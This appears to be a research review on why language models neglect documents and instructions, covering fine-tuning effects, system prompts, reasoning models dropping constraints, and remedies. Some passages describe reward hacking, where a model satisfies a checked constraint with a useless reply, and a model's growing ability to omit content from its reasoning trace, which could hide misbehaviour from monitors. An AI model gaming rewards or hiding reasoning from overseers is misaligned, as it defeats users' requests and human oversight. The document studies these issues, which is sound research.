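In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) gave models documents that contradicted well-known facts and measured how often the answers followed the document. As Llama 2 7B trained on TULU, a collection of instructions, the rate rose from 30% to 60%, then fell to about 35%, while the model's scores on standard benchmarks kept improving. One test used an instruction instead of a document, asking the model to complete "Absence makes the heart grow" so that the phrase ended in "heavy". The success rate rose from 40% to 70%,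 then declined.

Newly memorised facts don't explain the decline. Goyal and colleagues removed the training examples that named countries or their capitals, but the model's reliance on the document still fell for questions about capitals. Reliance also fell when they trained only on examples that came with a document, but it hardly fell when they removed the quarter of examples that the model could predict best without the document.

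They explain this by a shift in which examples supply most of the training signal. Early on, examples that need the document have a high loss, so they dominate training and the model learns to use the document. Once their loss has fallen, more of the signal comes from examples that the model can also answer from memory, and training on these pushes it back towards memory. This differs from gradient starvation, where the slower feature never gets learned properly, because the model does learn to use the document before it partly stops.

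Goyal and colleagues prove a version of this for a transformer with one layer. When the document and memory disagree, let

M = p(document's answer) / ( p(document's answer) + p(remembered answer) )

Under their assumptions and for a suitable learning rate, M rises in the first training step and falls in the second. This shows that the mechanism can produce a rise and fall, though a real model trains for thousands of steps and has many layers.

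The first part of a reply can also make information in the prompt redundant. Suppose the prompt names a country and asks for its five top goalscorers. During training, the model predicts each word from the correct words before it, so once it has the first player's name, it can infer the country without using the prompt. Similarly, when a robot arm is already moving towards the drawer, a policy can infer the task from the movement without using the instruction.

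Removing the redundant examples is simple if the data keep documents and questions separate, but many datasets don't, and the filtering lowered benchmark scores. Goyal and colleagues also tried adding examples with altered facts, equal to 10% of the original data. The model then followed altered biographies more often but did no better on altered quotations, and its accuracy on SQuAD, an ordinary reading test, fell from 76% to 62%. The new data helped mostly with cases that resembled it, as a crossed demonstration in one kitchen does.

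### The effect of chat markers

*On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) tested whether eight open models could retrieve a sentence hidden in a long, irrelevant text. Most did worse after instruction fine-tuning. Removing the chat template, the markers that show which text is the user's and which is the assistant's, improved performance again. The models had therefore kept most of their ability to find the sentence, but the markers suppressed it.

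Wang and colleagues used attention to estimate which training examples depended on the user's text. Only 10% to 23% of the instructions in three common datasets passed their threshold. They added a special token to those instructions during training and to every prompt during testing. This raised SQuAD scores by 0.2 to 2.9 points for all nine combinations of model and dataset. With the token, the models' attention to the user's text was also lower.

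The largest gain was for Llama 2 7B trained on ShareGPT, a set of chatbot conversations, where retrieval of the hidden sentence rose from 34% to 70%. However, this model's rating on a general test of assistants fell from 6.5 to 5.7. Ratings on that test fell in three of the nine cases and rose in the other six. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the token may also have taught the model other features of the few examples that carried it.

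Newer models still have trouble when a document contradicts what they have memorised. In *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), such contradictions lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 71% to 56%. On one set of questions with these contradictions, a method that filters the document and trains the model to attend to the contradictory parts raised the share of exact answers from 64.2% to 94.3%. Context-aware decoding, which amplifies the document's effect on the reply much as guidance amplifies the effect of a robot's instruction, scored 62.0%, slightly lower than the model scored without either method.

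All these tests count an answer as correct when the model repeats a false statement from the document. This measures reliance on the document well, but outside a test the user may prefer the model to question it.

### Training that increases reliance on documents

Training can also make a model rely more on the documents it is given. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, fine-tuned Qwen3 models on exam questions about health, economics, law and psychology. Every training question came with eight documents, and none, four or all eight of them were from the question's field. Training with a larger number of relevant documents made the models better at using helpful documents later, but less accurate without documents and more likely to follow misleading ones. Lee, Yoon and colleagues, in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, likewise found that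 training with documents shifts models away from stored knowledge.

This result and the apparently opposite one from Goyal and colleagues both make sense if a model's reliance on documents depends on how much they improve its predictions. A document lowers the loss a lot when it supplies an answer the model doesn't know, but very little when it only repeats what the model has memorised.

Uzunoglu and colleagues also give a short proof about stored knowledge. Let I_k(ρ) be the least information about a task that a model's weights must hold to keep its error at or below ρ, when its prompts contain k tokens. For a longer prompt of m tokens that includes the shorter one,

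I_m(ρ) ≤ I_k(ρ)

because the model could ignore the extra text and do as well as before. Like the bound for robots, this shows what a network can get away with, not what training will produce. In four artificial tasks, giving the models more worked examples in each training prompt steadily increased their reliance on those examples for operations on bits and strings, but not for digit arithmetic, and hardly for a simple cipher.

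Another experiment suggests that the dependence forms in the attention layers, which move information between tokens. Training only these layers made the models better with helpful documents but more vulnerable to misleading ones. Training only the feed-forward layers, which seem to store much of a model's factual knowledge, made the models more accurate without documents.

A model can get better at relying on a document while getting worse at following instructions about it. In *Dancing in Chains* (2024), fine-tuning the chatbot Vicuna-7B on tasks that require a document made its answers more faithful to the document but cut its instruction-following score by 37.9%. The drop also appeared among answers of similar length, so shorter answers didn't account for it.

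### Familiar tasks with the opposite instruction

To test instructions more directly, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, asked models to do familiar tasks in unfamiliar ways. The models had to choose a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, report the opposite of a text's sentiment, or double the answer to a sum. The measure of failure is

failure rate = (questions answered correctly under both instructions) / (questions answered correctly under the normal instruction)

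where "correctly" always refers to the original task. A model that ignores the unusual instruction therefore has a failure rate of 100%. Leaving out questions that the model can't normally answer keeps ignorance from looking like obedience.

The table shows results for three of the nine datasets, averaged over three wordings of each instruction. The models are all from the Qwen3.5 family and differ mainly in parameter count.

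| Task and dataset | 0.8 billion | 2 billion | 4 billion | 9 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a wrong option (RACE-Middle) | 95.7% | 98.0% | 80.7% | 25.1% | 4.2% |
| Report the opposite sentiment (Rotten Tomatoes) | 93.6% | 84.1% | 36.8% | 49.9% | 8.6% |
| Double the answer (MultiArith) | 60.7% | 21.5% | 19.9% | 5.2% | 17.7% |

The smallest model answered 70% of the RACE-Middle questions correctly under the normal instruction, and almost as many when told to answer incorrectly. Given that same instruction to answer incorrectly, the largest model nearly always avoided the right option. Larger models followed the unusual instructions better in most cases, but on MultiArith the 27-billion-parameter model returned the undoubled answer more often than the 9-billion-parameter one.

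A moderate failure rate is harder to interpret. Random guessing among four options would give 25%, the 9-billion model's score on RACE-Middle, and guessing between two sentiments would give 50%. In the arithmetic test, any wrong number counts as an avoided failure, even if it isn't double the answer. The 2-billion model's 21.5% on this test is based on only about eleven questions, because it solved 6% of the 180 normally.

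For the multiple-choice and sentiment tasks, Farajidizaji and Raina also turned off the model's reasoning mode and took its first output token as the answer. A small model might use the instruction but be unable to work out the right answer and change it in a single step. It would then lack skill, like a robot that touches the requested object and then drops it. Letting the model write out the normal answer first would help distinguish this lack of skill from ignoring the instruction.

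### What system prompts change inside a model

Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, measured how system prompts affect the internal states of 17 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. They ran 100 ordinary queries with and without each of 20 system prompts. For each layer, they compared the two sets of states, X and Y, using centred kernel alignment:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖ )

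A value of 1 means the states have the same structure, apart from rotation and overall scale. Usama and Chang counted a layer as changed if its average fell below 0.95.

In the 14 smaller models, prompts that assigned a persona, such as a Shakespearean actor, changed 50.3% of layers on average. Formatting instructions changed 44.5%, and restrictions to a subject area changed 26.2%. Safety instructions changed only 7.3%, not significantly different from the 4.9% for minimal prompts, which Usama and Chang designed to add almost nothing. Yet a linear probe could identify the prompt's category at every layer, with an average accuracy of 97.8%.

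They conclude that models register safety instructions but don't act on them deeply. Jiang and colleagues likewise used probes to recover the names of objects that their robots didn't fetch.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker for safety instructions because the queries covered general matters, such as factual questions and creative writing, where a safety instruction forbids little or nothing. Even a model that followed the instruction perfectly would process most of these queries in almost the same way without it. A fairer test would repeat the measurement with requests that the instruction forbids.

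A prompt that lifted all restrictions affected the layers in nearly the same pattern as the safety prompts, with an average correlation of 0.997. So the two kinds of prompt had similar-sized effects at each layer, but they may have moved the internal states in different directions.

There is better evidence that the changed layers matter. Usama and Chang replaced the states in the five most affected layers with those from a run without the system prompt. In 16 of the 17 models, this altered the output more than doing the same to the five least affected layers. But they used only coding queries and measured how much of the output was code, so the result provides little evidence about safety.

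### Where the comparison with robots weakens

Language models are trained on far more kinds of request than robot policies. The robot dataset RT-1 repeats a few hundred instructions, whereas Tülu 3's fine-tuning data draws on many datasets, including coding, mathematics and conversation. People may ask a model to summarise, translate or criticise the same article, so the article alone doesn't reveal the task. A model that ignored all instructions would therefore have a high training loss. Shortcuts can still survive in small parts of the data, as with the 250 invention questions, and an average over the whole dataset would hide them.

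The cue can also be part of the instruction. A tester can replace a robot's instruction without changing the kitchen, but replacing "elucidate" with "explain" changes both the cue and the wording of the request. Haiku 4.5 made errors with sums because it was too sensitive to wording, which is closer to base OpenVLA's trouble with paraphrases than to a robot doing the same thing whatever instruction it gets. Training data may encourage oversensitivity to wording and ignoring instructions in a similar way, but the two failures need different tests.

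Instructions in a prompt can also differ in rank, so ignoring one of them can be correct. A company's system prompt might require replies in French while the user asks for English, and a pasted email might contain instructions that the model shouldn't follow at all. If the company's and the user's instructions always agree in training, the model won't learn from the data which should take priority, so developers need examples in which they conflict. Testers also have to decide which instruction should take priority before they can score a reply. Usama and Chang tested one system prompt at a time with ordinary queries, so their results don't show what happens when a user contradicts the system prompt.

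## Why do reasoning models drop instructions, and what restores them?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before its final response. Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many maths or coding problems, a program checks its answers, and training makes successful replies more likely. If the program checks only the answer, training doesn't reward the model for following the user's other instructions, such as a language, a format or a word limit. Experiments partly support this explanation, but compliance sometimes rises under such training, and long or crowded prompts also cause failures.

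### When the reward checks only the answer

Suppose we tell a model to reason in French on half the training problems and in English on the other half. It solves 80% of problems when it reasons in English and, depending on the case, 80% or 70% in French. The table gives the average reward in each case for a model that follows the instruction and for one that always reasons in English.

| Policy | Reward for a right answer, French 80% accurate | Reward for a right answer, French 70% accurate | Reward only for a right answer in the right language, French 70% accurate |
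|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the instruction | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Always reasons in English | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

In the first case, the reward neither encourages nor discourages following the instruction. Compliance may still rise or fall, because training changes the same network to make it better at maths. In the second case, the reward discourages compliance, so training should push the model towards English. Only the third reward preserves the behaviour the user asked for.

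In the kitchen, the policy could infer the instruction from the scene. Here the language could be chosen at random, so a policy trained to imitate obedient replies would have to read the instruction because it couldn't infer the language from the problem. A model rewarded only for its answers doesn't have to read the instruction, however varied the instructions are.

### What training on answers did to compliance

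*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MathIF, a set of 420 maths problems, each with one to three added constraints that a program can check, such as avoiding commas or answering in Chinese. Qwen3-14B did best of the 23 reasoning models tested, meeting all the constraints on 50.71% of the problems.

They also trained four models themselves, using methods such as imitating a stronger model's reasoning traces and reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. The table shows how often each model met all the constraints.

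| Starting model | Before | Imitation | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.00% | 7.86% | 7.86% | 9.52% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.95% | 7.86% | 7.62% | 10.48% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.28% | 7.86% | 7.14% | 8.33% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.76% | 8.09% | 8.57% | 7.85% |

Compliance fell in every case, but most of the drops were small. One percentage point is about four problems, and after reinforcement learning alone, three of the models followed their instructions on between two and eight fewer problems each. Qwen2.5-7B fell much further, from 67 problems to 44. It fell further still after imitation training, which involves no reward. But Fu and colleagues kept only traces that ended in a correct answer, so they selected for much the same thing as a reward for correct answers does. None of the four models followed instructions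 well to begin with.

There is also some evidence that models have an incentive to ignore instructions. Adding constraints to the problems lowered the accuracy of 21 of the 23 models, in one case from 52.86% to 31.67%. If obeying a constraint makes a wrong answer more likely, then a reward based only on the answer favours ignoring the constraint.

Fu and colleagues also give a weaker argument for a trade-off. They found that in four models, replies that were both correct and compliant were rarer than replies that were only one or the other. With a weak model, this would happen even if correctness and compliance were independent. Qwen3-0.6B met the constraints 28% of the time and was correct 32% of the time, so by chance alone about 9% of its replies would be both, 19% only compliant and 23% only correct.

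In a later experiment, Wei, Su and colleagues (*Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, 2026) trained two models on maths with rewards based only on the answer, then sampled 32 replies to each prompt in two general tests of instruction following, IFEval and IFBench.

| Model and test | Change in average success, in points | Change in prompts with at least one success in 32, in points |
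|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, IFEval | +6.5 | −9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, IFBench | +3.2 | −6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, IFEval | +7.9 | −11.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, IFBench | +1.6 | −3.7 |

After the maths training, a single reply was therefore more likely to comply with the prompt's instructions, even though nothing had rewarded compliance. But the model's replies to the same prompt had also become more uniform, so prompts that it used to get right some of the time moved towards always or never. The prompts it never gets right are a problem for later training, because reinforcement learning can't strengthen a reply that the model doesn't produce.

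The results don't directly contradict MathIF, because each model had only one training run and these prompts aren't maths problems with constraints attached. But they fit the first column of the French example better than the second. With no incentive either way, compliance can drift up as well as down.

Reasoning before a reply doesn't always hurt instruction-following. In *The Instruction Gap*, Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed (2026) ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on 600 customer queries with its reasoning mode on and off. It broke 1,094 instructions with reasoning and 1,202 without, as counted by another language model. The researchers work for Yellow.ai, which uses such models. Their instructions covered things like tone and subject area, which a model may handle better if it thinks about them first.

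### Instructions about the reasoning itself

An answer-only reward doesn't score the reasoning trace, so instructions about the trace should be especially easy to lose. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, October 2025) tested this with 300 questions and six open models. Each question came with one instruction, such as to use only capital letters. In one condition the instruction applied to the reasoning trace, and in the other to an explanation in the final response.

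On average, the models followed the instruction in 15.6% of reasoning traces and 57.3% of final responses. No model ever reasoned entirely in capitals or in JSON when told to. Scores were higher for instructions about which language to reason in, where every model reached at least 27% and DeepSeek-R1 reached 100%. But a model that always reasoned in English would score 27%, because 14 of the 52 language instructions asked for English.

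Kwon and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning on answers may be the cause. The gap fits that idea, but they didn't compare models before and after such training. The models may also have had plenty of practice with instructions about final responses and almost none with instructions about traces. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) gives the reinforcement learning explanation some indirect support. In its experiments with small Qwen2.5 models, rewarding the outcome alone wasn't enough to make the written reasoning matter to the answer, or to make it point clearly to one.

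Models also followed instructions less often on harder material. Across the five question datasets, the correlation between a model's accuracy and its compliance in the trace averaged 0.78. It stayed positive for all six models after Kwon and colleagues controlled for reasoning length. Five datasets are very few for a correlation, so the agreement between models is more persuasive than any single correlation.

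Newer models seem to have more control over their reasoning traces. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. In one test, models were told to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but had trouble keeping it up over tens of thousands of words, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) likewise reports that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase a model's control over its reasoning.

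These findings and ReasonIF can both be right. They concern models about a year apart, and leaving out a topic is a different task from writing in capitals. Also, by the reward argument, answer-only training doesn't protect compliance, but reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily destroy it, and a developer's full training may well reward following some instructions.

Kwon and colleagues want better control of the trace because a user could then ask for reasoning in Arabic, or in a format that software can check. But AISI worries about such control because people use the trace to catch misbehaviour, and a model that can omit whatever it is told to omit may also be able to hide what a monitor is looking for.

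### Does the instruction fade, or does something crowd it out?

A model might also follow its instruction at first and then follow it less as the text grows. Attention weights add up to one, so if a network gave every token equal weight, a 20-token instruction would get 10% of the attention in a 200-token text and 0.1% in a 20,000-token one. Trained networks don't weight tokens equally, but the instruction still competes with more tokens in a longer text. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) analyses how a prompt's influence decays with length and cites earlier work in which models began to depart from their system prompt within a few rounds of conversation.

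Longer texts usually contain more material that resembles what the model needs. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) separates the two effects by varying length and content independently while measuring attention in the same trials. On its retrieval task, competing passages caused most of the drop in performance that came with length. Length alone may still do some harm. In an earlier experiment that the paper discusses, researchers hid all the distracting text from the model's attention, and performance still fell by at least 7.9% at 30,000 tokens.

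Other retrieval results also point to competition. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model read a stream of updates to several named values and had to report the latest value of each. With the length held fixed, Llama 4 Maverick was right almost every time with two names and less than 5% of the time with 46.

Obeying an instruction is different from retrieving a fact, since a model can remember a rule and still break it. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026), compliance dropped as the accompanying task became more demanding, even though the instruction was prominent and always in the same position, so distance from the instruction can't explain the drop.

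Instructions also compete with each other. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) asked five models for a short essay that obeyed between 10 and 160 rules at once, and by 80 rules almost no essay obeyed them all. This result makes compliance sound worse than it is, because a model that followed each of 80 rules 95% of the time, independently, would obey all 80 in only 0.95⁸⁰, or about 1.7%, of its essays.

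Fu and colleagues favour the explanation that models drop instructions on MathIF because a long trace separates the constraint from the answer. Models complied less when their traces were longer, but harder problems also lead to longer traces. To separate length from difficulty, the researchers made one model keep reasoning by adding "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. On the easiest problems, the share of constraints it met fell steadily as they did this more often. This is better evidence that extra reasoning reduces compliance, but distance may not be the cause, because the added reasoning was also new content that could compete with the constraint.

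Distance from the instruction poorly explains the ReasonIF results. The final response is further from the instruction than the reasoning trace is, yet the models followed instructions about the response nearly four times as often as instructions about the trace. In one of Kwon and colleagues' examples, DeepSeek-R1 was told to reason in fewer than five words but exceeded the limit by restating the instruction at the start of its trace.

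For other instructions, such as writing in capital letters, a single lapse counts as failure, so the scores don't distinguish a model that never complied from one that complied at first and then lapsed. Scoring each part of the trace separately would help to determine whether the model lacks the habit of complying or the instruction loses influence as the trace goes on.

### Rewarding compliance

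The obvious remedy is to reward the model for following the instruction. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) used a reward that checked nothing else to train five model set-ups, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on requests with constraints that a program could check. A language model then rated how well the replies answered the request.

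| Training | Constraints met | Quality, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 27.0% | 4.51 |
| Reward for constraints only | 44.9% | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.6% | 4.59 |

The reward argument also applies in reverse, since the model has no incentive to answer the question when the program checks only the constraint. Commercial models can show the same weakness. When a request required the reply to contain exactly five numbers, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave little more than the digits 0 to 4. That reply satisfied the constraint but scored 2.00 for quality, compared with 9.33 for the model's reply to the same request without the constraint.

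CALIF is Yoon and colleagues' remedy. Let x be the request, c the constraint and y the reply. By Bayes' rule,

log p(y | x, c) = log p(c | x, y) + log p(y | x) − log p(c | x)

The last term is the same for every reply. A reward for meeting constraints stands in for the first term but leaves out the second, which measures how natural the reply would be as an answer to the request alone. Adding the second term directly to the reward taught models to write predictable, repetitive text. CALIF therefore takes two replies from the original model, one with the constraint and one without, and measures how likely each is as a reply to the request alone. In the usual case, a new reply that meets at least one constraint gets a bonus if its likelihood falls between those two values, and any reply above the higher value gets nothing.

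CALIF kept answer quality at its original level but achieved less than half the gain in compliance. It also carried over better to instructions that a program can't check. On three benchmarks scored against detailed criteria, models trained with CALIF beat the originals in 40 of 45 comparisons, while those trained only on constraints did so in 14.

A language model can also grade the reply against a checklist. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) reports that rewards from such grading substantially improve instruction following, but that the result depends heavily on the quality of the grader and the checklist.

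Rewarding compliance can also damage reasoning. When Wei and colleagues trained models only to follow instructions, the models increasingly began with an answer to a maths problem instead of working through it, and they found fewer correct solutions even in 32 attempts. They may still have been able to solve the problems, since changing how a reply began affected whether the model went on to reach a solution.

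Training on maths afterwards helped only partly. The training signal comes from differences between replies to the same prompt, so the method needs prompts that the model answers correctly only some of the time. Within 20 training steps, the share of such prompts fell from 33.6% to 1.6%, while about half of all prompts still never produced a correct answer. When maths training came first, instruction training erased much of what the maths training had gained. A strong penalty for moving away from the maths-trained model prevented most of that loss, but also gave the smallest gains in compliance.

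For instructions about the trace, Kwon and colleagues tried imitation instead. They rewrote a model's own traces so that 95% of them obeyed the instructions they were given, then fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on the rewritten traces.

| Training examples | Instructions followed in the trace | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 77% |
| 238 | 27% | 73% |
| 953 | 44% | 68% |

The researchers attribute the loss of accuracy to overfitting, since the training questions differed from the test questions. A broader set of training examples might prevent this, but they didn't test one.

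Training on ranked instructions teaches a model to resolve conflicts by putting the developer's system prompt above the user's request, and both above text from tools. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites later work which found that models don't reliably follow such rankings, and that claims of authority or expertise can influence them more than an instruction's formal rank. A ranking also wouldn't help a model follow a request to avoid commas, because that request doesn't conflict with any other instruction.

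### Repeating the instruction

Repeating an instruction requires no training. Fu and colleagues repeated the constraint at the end of the reasoning, just before the final answer. Qwen3-32B then met all its constraints on 59.3% of MathIF problems, up from 43.8%, but its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. A much smaller DeepSeek model gained 4.5 points of compliance and lost 9.3 points of accuracy. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B met hardly any more of its constraints, and its accuracy dropped from 51.9% to 30.0%. Fu and colleagues call the loss of accuracy modest, which is fair only for Qwen3-32B, the largest of the three.

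*The Compliance Gap* (2026) put the same instructions in different parts of a prompt. Models complied 26% of the time when the instruction was in a tool description and 65% of the time when the prompt repeated it. But the content of the instruction explained four times as much of the variation in compliance as its position did, so if models are generally bad at following an instruction, moving or repeating it won't be enough to fix that.

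Worked examples seem to help little. In *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, Lim and Lim (2025) asked models to answer multiple-choice questions with only a letter, a number or a Roman numeral. Putting three correctly formatted examples in the prompt gave no significant improvement.

A developer with access to the network can also increase its attention to the instruction, much as guidance gives a robot's instruction more weight. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* tests a boost that grows with the logarithm of the text's length, to offset the expected decay. The boost increased compliance and made the model only slightly worse at predicting text, but the model also started to echo the instruction in its replies. In conversations, a constant boost of the same average size worked just as well, so the benefit came from the overall increase in attention rather than from scaling the boost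 with length.
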